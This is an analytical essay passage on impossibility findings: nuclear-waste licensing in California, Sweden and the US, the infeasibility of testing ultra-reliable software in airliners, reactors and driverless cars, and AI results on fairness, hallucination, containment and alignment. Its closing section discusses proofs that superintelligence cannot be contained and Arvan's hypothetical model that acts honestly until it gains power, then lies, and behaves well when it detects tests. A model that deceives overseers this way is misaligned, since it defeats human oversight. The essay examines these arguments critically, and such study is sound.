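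The State Power Board applied to fuel one of the finished reactors, Ringhals 3. Its case consisted of KBS-1 and reprocessing contracts with a French state company (Johansson and Steen, 1978, *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*). The government sent KBS-1 to reviewers in Sweden and abroad. Rydberg thought most of the reviews were favourable, but the People's Campaign Against Nuclear Power (Folkkampanjen) writes in *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem* that the reviewers criticised almost every detail. The campaign also points out that 23 foreign bodies reviewed KBS-1 but only six reviewed KBS-2, and that many of the harshest critics were missing from the second review. Elam and Sundqvist found that each party in the dispute looked for experts who supported it.

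On 5 October 1978 the government refused permission only because KBS had not shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed. It accepted everything else. Centre Party members saw this as a capitulation, and the coalition broke up the same month.

The companies drilled more holes, mainly at Sternö on the south coast, and the Nuclear Power Inspectorate had to judge the results. The Inspectorate had no geologists, so it appointed eight. According to the campaign, seven of them concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The Inspectorate's board, most of whose members were politicians, approved the site anyway by a majority. The board relied on a part of the site where the companies had not drilled and so had found no cracks. *Model or Muddle*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, confirms this detail and reports that people came to call such holes "political boreholes".

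The board argued that "the importance of the rock barrier must not be exaggerated" if the other barriers worked. That is fair for a design with several barriers, and the requirement in KBS's own summary is for rock that lets little water through, which is looser than requiring rock without cracks. But the government had refused permission because of this barrier. Treating it as less important after the drilling went badly looks more like a way to reach a decision than a finding that the site had passed.

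### Twelve reactors and one repository

A new Liberal government accepted KBS-1 in 1979 and issued permits for Ringhals 3 and another reactor, Forsmark 1. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Sweden's parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power, and a temporary law stopped anyone from fuelling new reactors in the meantime, even those with permits. In March 1980, 58% of voters chose options that allowed up to twelve reactors, and four reactors started up on the basis of KBS-1.

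The last two reactors needed a new decision. The Social Democrats had returned to power in 1982, and their energy minister refused to apply the Stipulation Act, arguing that nobody could guarantee absolute safety. In 1984 Parliament replaced the Act with a law that kept neither of the original readings of "absolutely safe". The new law requires owners to "safely handle and dispose of" the waste and to carry out research, which the government reviews every three years. In June 1984 the government approved a third design, KBS-3, and the two reactors received their fuel.

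The Stipulation Act delayed the first two reactors by roughly three years at most, and about one of those years was due to Three Mile Island and the referendum. The referendum, rather than the Act, limited the total to twelve reactors. After the vote, Parliament also decided to close all the reactors by 2010, but it later abandoned that deadline. Since 2009 the law has allowed companies to replace old reactors with new ones. *Model or Muddle* explains that none had done so by 2014 because there was too much generating capacity, wind power was growing quickly, and a new reactor would probably have needed subsidies.

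But the Act also left Sweden with a serious disposal programme, funded by a charge on nuclear electricity. The companies kept working on KBS-3, which places spent fuel in copper canisters packed in clay. Local protests stopped much of the early test drilling, so in the 1990s the companies' waste firm, SKB, started looking for towns that would volunteer. It chose a site at Forsmark in 2009 and applied for a licence in 2011. By then, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had reported that water can corrode copper even without oxygen, which contradicted an important assumption in SKB's case. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had better evidence about the canisters, while the radiation safety authority recommended approval.

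According to Lindahl's *Final disposal for used nuclear fuel*, the government gave permission in January 2022 after finding that the revised application met the law's requirements. SKB began construction in January 2025 and expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s. If it does, Sweden will have its solution about 60 years after the industry had to show that one existed. The long wait suggests that a nine-month study could establish only that disposal was plausible. It doesn't prove that KBS was wrong in 1977, since the barriers are still recognisably the same.

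### Federal regulators and "reasonable assurance"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors nationwide, never required a repository to be available before it would license new plants. In 1979 a federal appeals court told it to consider whether off-site storage would be available by the time the reactors' licences expired and, if not, whether the spent fuel could stay safely on site. The NRC decided to address the broader question of whether it had "reasonable assurance" that safe permanent disposal would be available at all.

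In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that it was confident nuclear waste could be disposed of safely, and it expected a repository by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it kept that conclusion but moved the date to 2025. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the repository, but the Obama administration abandoned that site in 2010. Later that year the NRC again kept its conclusion, but replaced the date with a finding that a repository would be available "when necessary". It added that fuel could safely remain at a plant for 60 years after the plant closed.

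In June 2012 the appeals court in Washington threw out the NRC's 2010 findings. According to Wyoming Public Media (2012), the judges wrote that the agency seemed to have no long-term plan beyond "hoping for a geologic repository". They ordered it to study what would happen if the country never built one, and to look more carefully at leaks and fires in the storage pools. That August the NRC stopped issuing new reactor licences and licence renewals until it had done so. Its staff kept reviewing applications, and existing reactors could keep running even if their licences expired during the wait.

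Licensing resumed after two years, when the NRC adopted a new rule in August 2014. The rule was based on a study of three cases, in which fuel stays in storage for 60 years after a plant closes, for another century after that, or forever. For the last case, the NRC assumed that somebody would always look after the fuel and replace the casks every hundred years. The same court upheld the rule in 2016. In the terms used for impossibility theorems, the rule was a workaround, because the NRC dropped the assumption that the waste needs a permanent disposal site before anyone produces more of it.

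It is hard to find a reactor that the pause prevented. The first new reactor licensed afterwards was Fermi 3 in Michigan, in 2015, and its owner has not built it. Cheap natural gas had already made most such projects unattractive. The pause was short because the judges applied a law that requires agencies to study environmental harm before they act, but not to avoid it. The NRC could therefore satisfy the judges with an analysis, whereas California's Energy Commission needs an actual technology.

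### Who certifies that a problem is solved?

| | California | Sweden | Federal licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as proof | A demonstrated and federally approved means of disposal | A plan and a site for "absolutely safe" storage | Reasonable assurance; from 2014, a study of storage with or without disposal |
| Who has to supply it | The federal government | The reactor owners | The NRC |
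| Who judges it | The state Energy Commission | The government, advised by the Inspectorate | The NRC, subject to the courts |
| What happened | Never met, still in force | Accepted in 1979, rewritten in 1984 | Rewritten several times |

The second row probably explains much of the difference between California and Sweden. Swedish companies could end their own delay by producing a plan, and they did so very quickly because they had two expensive reactors standing idle. A Californian utility could do almost nothing to meet the state's condition, because Congress has made disposing of spent fuel a federal responsibility. The Swedish arrangement was far better at getting people to work on the problem, but it also gave them a strong motive to declare it solved.

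The people who judged whether the condition had been met also had motives. In Sweden, the decision fell to politicians who had campaigned for or against the reactors, and the one body that had asked independent geologists for advice overruled the geologists. The NRC was judging the basis of its own licences, and changed course only when a court intervened. California's commissioners were under less pressure, since the state's utilities had mostly lost interest and the finding required a federal approval that did not exist. The need for federal approval also made it much harder to meet the condition by reinterpreting it. Anyone drafting a similar condition, including those who want to prohibit superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, would have to choose between these ways of judging whether it has been met.

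Sweden's case also shows that the timing of a condition matters. The companies had spent most of the money on the two reactors by the time the Act passed, so refusing permission would have meant writing off finished power stations. California exempted plants in that position and applied its rule only to planned projects. The one company it affected gave up within two years.

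## Aircraft software and driverless cars whose safety cannot be shown by testing

Testing the software that flies an airliner to the standard people want would take more than 100,000 years. Regulators have a similar problem with nuclear waste repositories, which they have to judge from calculations because nobody can watch one for 100,000 years. Parnas had objected that nobody could test missile defence software under realistic conditions. Engineers can test aircraft software that way, but not for long enough. This finding rules out testing as one way to verify safety to that standard, and the builders of airliners, reactors and driverless cars have all gone ahead in spite of it.

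### Why the test takes three billion hours

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r has to keep going until a system with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long:

e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05, so t = (ln 20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The most common target for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. If the system fails once during the test, the test has to be longer.

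The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of service, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind had prompted their 1993 paper.

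Engineers routinely make such claims about hardware without testing for so long, because parts wear out at measurable rates and a spare in a separate box usually doesn't fail at the same moment. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. A design mistake is in every copy from the start and stays hidden until certain inputs expose it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the ways people hoped to avoid the long test. They found one real exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough. The exception doesn't apply to a flight control system, which gets ten or more inputs a second.

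### Repairs, spare versions and good reputations

Programmers normally repair each error they find, so the program improves during testing. Statisticians had built models that extrapolate this improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. But the errors that remain are the ones that rarely appear, and waiting for the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large real systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

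Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification and let the versions vote. Suppose that three versions each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is roughly

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹².

If the versions failed independently, a system running once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours, although nobody had tested any version beyond a few million runs. Without that assumption, the same figures imply only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

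John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. An input that one team mishandled is probably a hard one, so the other teams are more likely to have mishandled it too.

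Experiments like this can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish it for very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli imagined versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Somebody could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that they failed independently. The estimate of the system's reliability would then be several hundred times too good.

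Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a tester may reasonably believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. To be confident about the billion hours, the tester has to have been nearly confident before the test began.

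Such confidence could in principle come from the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester again starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that people know the earlier products met their targets. Combining a good record with a long test helps only a little. Mathematical proofs help more with small programs but, as Parnas had objected, they are only as good as the specification.

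The software may still be reliable. American telephone exchanges ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only from the record of many exchanges in use. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that developers might well reach the reliability they wanted, but would not know they had until the product had been in service for a very long time.

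The formula t ≈ 3/r is a theorem, given its assumptions. But the claim that nobody can meet the requirement is an infeasibility finding, because it depends on how many machines people can run and for how long, which turned out to matter a great deal for cars.

### Airliners

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* reports that regulators certified the aircraft although an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that nobody could fully verify its software. The computers can also protect the aircraft against some pilot errors, so refusing certification would have sacrificed some safety as well as money.

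Regulators dealt with this problem by explicitly excluding software faults from the US target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The committee that wrote DO-178, the industry's software standard, looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors. It set none because it decided that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later edition of the standard still gives no guidance on such methods, for the same reason.

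Instead, the standard regulates how companies develop the software. They must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, have other people review the work, and test more thoroughly the more harm a failure could do. For the most critical software, the tests have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that lets a device operate only if A is true and either B or C is true. There are eight combinations of A, B and C, but four tests are enough:

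| A | B | C | Device operates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | yes |
| false | true | false | no |
| true | false | false | no |
| true | false | true | yes |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. Testing like this is very expensive, and studies have not yet confirmed that it is worth the cost.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that the regulators wanted a very low probability of failure, could not confirm it, and so accepted an insufficient method. That description is fair, but the method has worked better than critics in 1993 had reason to expect. Butler and Finelli wrote that without a major change in design and verification, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Airline accident rates have fallen since then, for many reasons, while the amount of software on board has grown enormously.

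The worst exception supports one of their warnings. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required. A process that mainly checks code against requirements is poorly suited to finding dangerous requirements.

### Reactors

British nuclear inspectors instead limited what anyone could claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite a draft guide of 1991 under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs the system to act, for example by shutting the reactor down. By the same formula as before, 95% confidence in that figure requires about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible in a laboratory.

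If the plant needs more reliability than this, it has to get it from another source, such as a separate system. If the first system fails once in 10,000 demands, the second fails once in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million demands. Independence is still an assumption, but it is a much safer one when the second system uses different technology than when it is another program written from the same specification.

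Britain was then building Sizewell B in Suffolk, its first reactor with a computerised main protection system. A separate system that uses no software can also shut the reactor down. So the inspectors allowed the software, but did not let the plant's safety depend on it alone.

### Driving to safety

Car companies faced the same problem two decades later. In their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Crashes kill over 30,000 Americans a year, but Americans drive so much that this is only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives how far driverless cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they do at least as well. It assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock calculated the figures for deaths, and the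 other rows apply their formula to the rates they list.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

This is the best case, in which the cars have no fatal crashes. Even excellent cars will sometimes have them, and then the tester has to estimate a rate. If the rate were like that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes. Google's test fleet had by then covered about 1.3 million miles.

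Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, but did not conclude that the cars should be withheld. They called for new ways of testing, warned that these might not remove the uncertainty either, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in.

Their report used the same logic as the 1993 papers but did not mention them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) found the omission disappointing but saw nothing outdated about the calculation.

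The target for cars is much easier. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, which is some 270 times the target failure rate for airliner systems. Running 1,000 cars is also much cheaper than running 1,000 airliners.

### Releasing the cars anyway

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. No federal rule required Waymo to show beforehand that its cars were safer than human drivers.

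Waymo used other evidence. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police in the first million miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The company also tested how well its cars avoid collisions, and put simulated cars into reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but the software will naturally do well in crashes caused by speeding or drunk driving, since it does neither. The reconstructions also can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

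Waymo puts its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with tests and analyses supporting each step. The company says it checks every new version of the software against set criteria before release.

Its competitor Cruise, owned by General Motors, also released driverless taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise car. The car then drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it, when most drivers would have stayed where they were. California regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The accident and Cruise's handling of it did more to stop a driverless car programme than the RAND calculation had.

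### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They had about three of these serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

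*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large benefit. The institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The institute could not assess any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

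The distance is now very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, though they did not directly cause either. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who calculated that this was a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, about 1.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of two or more would be almost even, so two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers.

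The same problem affects a New York report that puts Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the report's statistical case.

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to support a finding on deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison would need around two billion miles. Waymo averaged about 16 million miles a month between September 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach two billion in roughly nine more years. It will probably take less time, since earlier projections underestimated Waymo's growth. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need some 20 years to drive 300 million miles. Hubbard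 (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026.

### The critics' objections

Some of the criticism concerns the comparison with human drivers. Zipper's experts noted that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, and that its remote staff sometimes help the cars. Waymo's figures leave out motorways for both its cars and human drivers, so they can't show how safe the cars would be there. The remote help matters less, as long as it remains part of the service, because the risk to passengers depends on the cars and staff together.

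Koopman also objected that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This surely explains some of the benefit, but not most of it. Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved, and reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Airbags also go off in an empty car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%.

Software updates are a more serious difficulty. Koopman argues that every update potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it, and told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major ones. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and one researcher suspected a flawed update. If Waymo released a new version every week, each would drive about four million miles before the next replaced it. The table above suggests that this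 is just enough to learn something about injuries and far too little for deaths. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the data would make it statistically weaker. Both points are true, but they don't answer Koopman's objection. Pooled data from past versions is evidence about the development process, and Littlewood and Strigini had shown that such evidence provides little certainty about the next product.

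Adding more cars also has a limit that the formula doesn't account for. The cars all run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major junctions.

### What the limit changed

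The testing limit doesn't seem to have kept any of these technologies out of use, but it did change what their builders had to show. Aircraft regulators examine how a company works, and car companies write safety cases. British nuclear inspectors reduced the claim to a testable one. Waymo likewise claims fewer injuries and makes no statistical claim about deaths. The airliner industry instead kept its target of one failure in a billion hours but doesn't apply it to software.

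The limit also strengthened the argument for a backup, which is easiest to provide when the system has a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, but an airliner has to keep flying. A driverless car that cannot handle a situation can usually stop and request help, although the San Francisco power cut showed that stopping is not always harmless.

The calculation may even have helped the case for releasing driverless cars. If no company can drive enough test miles beforehand, the only way to find out how safe the cars are is to release them. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But that result assumes the cars are already slightly better, which nobody could verify in advance. Waymo dealt with this by starting in one city and expanding as the record improved. Gradual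 release is reasonable when each failure hurts a few people and the company can learn from it, but it would have been a poor way to test a reactor's protection system.

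## Impossibility results about AI and how developers responded

Researchers have published impossibility results about many kinds of AI besides driverless cars, from the risk scores that courts use to superintelligent systems that nobody has built. Experts accept the theorems about fairness and false statements, and developers have mostly responded by choosing a slightly different goal. The claims that nobody can align or contain advanced AI are much more contested, mainly over their assumptions.

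### Two kinds of fairness

American courts use statistical scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica journalists studied one of these scores, COMPAS, using records of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because black and white defendants who received them reoffended at about the same rate.

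Both sides had their facts right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that was possible. Four quantities describe how well such a score works in a group of people:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The precision, PPV (for "positive predictive value"), is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating.
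- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating.

A fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group gets a high-risk rating and reoffends. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and all the wrong ones go to the fraction 1 − p of the group that doesn't reoffend. It follows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a risk score has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. If the base rate in one group is 0.5, the score correctly flags 400 of its 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 people, a false-positive rate of 20%. If the base rate in the other group is 0.2, the score correctly flags 160 of its 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, a false-positive rate of 5%. When base rates differ, no score can have equal precision and equal error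 rates in both groups unless its high-risk ratings are always right.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had equal precision and equal false-negative rates for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

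The gap matters if courts punish people for a high rating. In the example with false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, suppose a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence. People in the first group who would not have reoffended would then serve 0.3 years more on average than their counterparts in the second.

Courts kept using COMPAS scores. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had ruled in July 2016 that judges could consider them at sentencing if they also received a written warning about the scores' limits, and the US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2017. Northpointe changed its name to Equivant and kept selling COMPAS. In 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, which requires federal prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending.

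The theorem may even have helped Northpointe. ProPublica had presented the unequal error rates as evidence of bias, but any imperfect score that was fair in Northpointe's sense would have had them in this population. No score can be fair in every sense, but a court that wants to use scores can pick the sense it prefers. Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so statistics can't determine which sense is right.

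### False statements by language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a model must hallucinate at a certain rate if its probabilities match its training data well. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Other researchers used an argument like Turing's to prove that every possible model gets some questions wrong.

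OpenAI replied in September 2025 with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai, who had joined the company, wrote with Vempala and two colleagues. The company's summary was that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. The paper blamed their persistence partly on the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing always pays. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess that is right with probability c then earns an average of

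c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

This workaround drops the assumption that the model always answers, and it seems to help. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, while a newer small model was wrong 26% of the time and declined to answer about half the questions. The newer model also gave slightly fewer right answers, 22% compared with 24%, so the improvement came from declining to answer rather than from getting more questions right.

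### The halting argument against containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known proof about controlling superintelligence, which was already public in a 2016 preprint with the same title. The proof works like the earlier one about programs that print the word "fire", but replaces printing the word with a harmful act. Given any program, one can build a new program that runs it isolated from the world, so that it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when the original one stops, so a perfect checker for harm would solve the halting problem.

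The proof is correct, and it rules out a single checker that always gives a correct answer for every program. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input, so its guards would have to check every possible program. They also define containment as blocking harmful actions while allowing all harmless ones. A guard that blocks whatever it can't verify would be safe, but it would not count as containment because it would also block some harmless actions.

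They concede that approximate methods could reduce the problem to "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most people would presumably consider that a success, but nobody knows how to build such a method either.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered limiting AI to programs that people can verify, but rejected the idea because a superintelligent machine would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would take in the state of the world. This isn't convincing, because a general-purpose language allows programs that nobody can analyse but doesn't require them. Microsoft's Terminator tool, for example, proved that many ordinary programs stop.

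The 2016 preprint's own example supports the same point. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify all busy beavers. The preprint reported that it was still unknown whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. However, some programs with six states look far harder, so the example also supports the worry that verification becomes difficult very quickly as programs grow.

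### Is misalignment inevitable?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, including the computer scientist Hector Zenil, draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026), states that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general AI.

The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* contains the central proof. In it, an AI agent runs some program T in the background. The agent's outputs settle on a constant answer if T stops, and keep changing if T never stops. Anyone who could always determine whether an agent's behaviour will settle could therefore solve the halting problem. The proof depends on the assumption that agents can run any program for an unlimited time.

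This rules out a general method for predicting whether agents will settle down, but it doesn't show that every agent is misaligned. Theorems of this kind, such as Rice's theorem, apply only to a property that some programs have and others lack. If every possible AI were misaligned, a checker could answer "misaligned" every time and always be right. Anyone who uses Rice's theorem to prove that nobody can check for alignment has therefore assumed that aligned programs exist. It may still be true that nobody can find an aligned program that is also very capable, but the halting problem doesn't settle that.

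Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. They infer that a general AI will encounter such statements, have to rely on rules of thumb, and so behave unpredictably. This argument seems even weaker, because being unable to prove a statement about arithmetic has no clear connection with harming people.

One response to the supposed impossibility is to build a variety of competing agents so that no single one can dominate. Researchers who propose this tested how easily chatbots influence each other in ten debates on ethical questions, which produced 1,029 comments. In the debates between commercial models, a human made provocative arguments. In the debates between freely available models, two of the models were instructed to do so. The freely available models changed their positions more often and expressed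 a wider range of views. This is reasonable evidence about how chatbots argue, but little evidence about whether one AI would restrain another that was trying to cause harm.

The preprint also claims that the chance of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. That would be true if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict, and AI models that learn from similar data may well do the same. The preprint concludes by recommending more AI agents, so even people who fully accept its impossibility argument might not slow down.

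*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the halting argument to AI that rewrites itself. It proves that if a way of rewriting makes at least one safe program unsafe, no general method can determine, for every program, whether that rewriting will change whether the program is safe. Developers could avoid the theorem by forbidding unrestricted rewriting. The paper excludes this option by definition, since it treats a system that eventually stops rewriting itself as no longer general. But developers who wanted a useful and verifiable system would have no reason to care whether it met this definition.

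### Obedience, prediction and control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the survey of impossibility results, has argued for years that people can't control superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) includes a short argument in which someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so full control is impossible. But this rules out only an AI that follows every conceivable order, including contradictory ones, which nobody needs.

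Yampolskiy's broader argument is that people could not fully predict, understand or verify a superintelligent system, and that control seems to require all three. This assumes that partial understanding is not enough, yet people manage employees whose decisions they can't fully predict. That comparison is less reassuring when the employee is far more intelligent than the manager, so Yampolskiy's conclusion might be right even though the theorems don't establish it.

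Nobody has shown that people can control superintelligence, so Yampolskiy wants its developers to show this before they build it. This is the most practical part of his case, and it doesn't rely on a theorem. It reverses the burden of proof, much as California's law on nuclear waste did.

### What finite evidence can't show

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, calls alignment "a fool's errand" in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), which summarises an academic paper. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. The first is to tell people the truth, and the second is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, and then lie. Both rules fit everything that anyone could observe before the model gains power, as do infinitely many others. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know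 which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves, even if they study its inner workings, because all their evidence comes from a tiny fraction of the situations it might face.

This rules out certainty based on finite evidence. Arvan's further claim that safety tests provide only an illusion of progress depends on assuming that researchers have no good reason to prefer one rule that fits the evidence over another. The same assumption would undermine every prediction, since the evidence that a bridge will hold tomorrow also fits the rule that it will hold only until midnight. Engineers trust the bridge because they understand the steel and know of nothing that would change at midnight.

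The comparison with a bridge isn't entirely fair, though. Arvan points out that language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that a misaligned model would have a reason to behave well until it could safely stop. Passing tests is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a bridge. This also gives researchers a reason to look inside models for signs of deception, which could provide useful evidence even if it never provides certainty.

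Arvan instead proposes making AI behave adequately the way societies make people behave, through police, military and social practices. Societies rely on these practices without knowing for certain what anyone will do. If such practices are good enough for AI, the impossibility of certainty is no reason to give up on safety.

### Five barriers and one assumption

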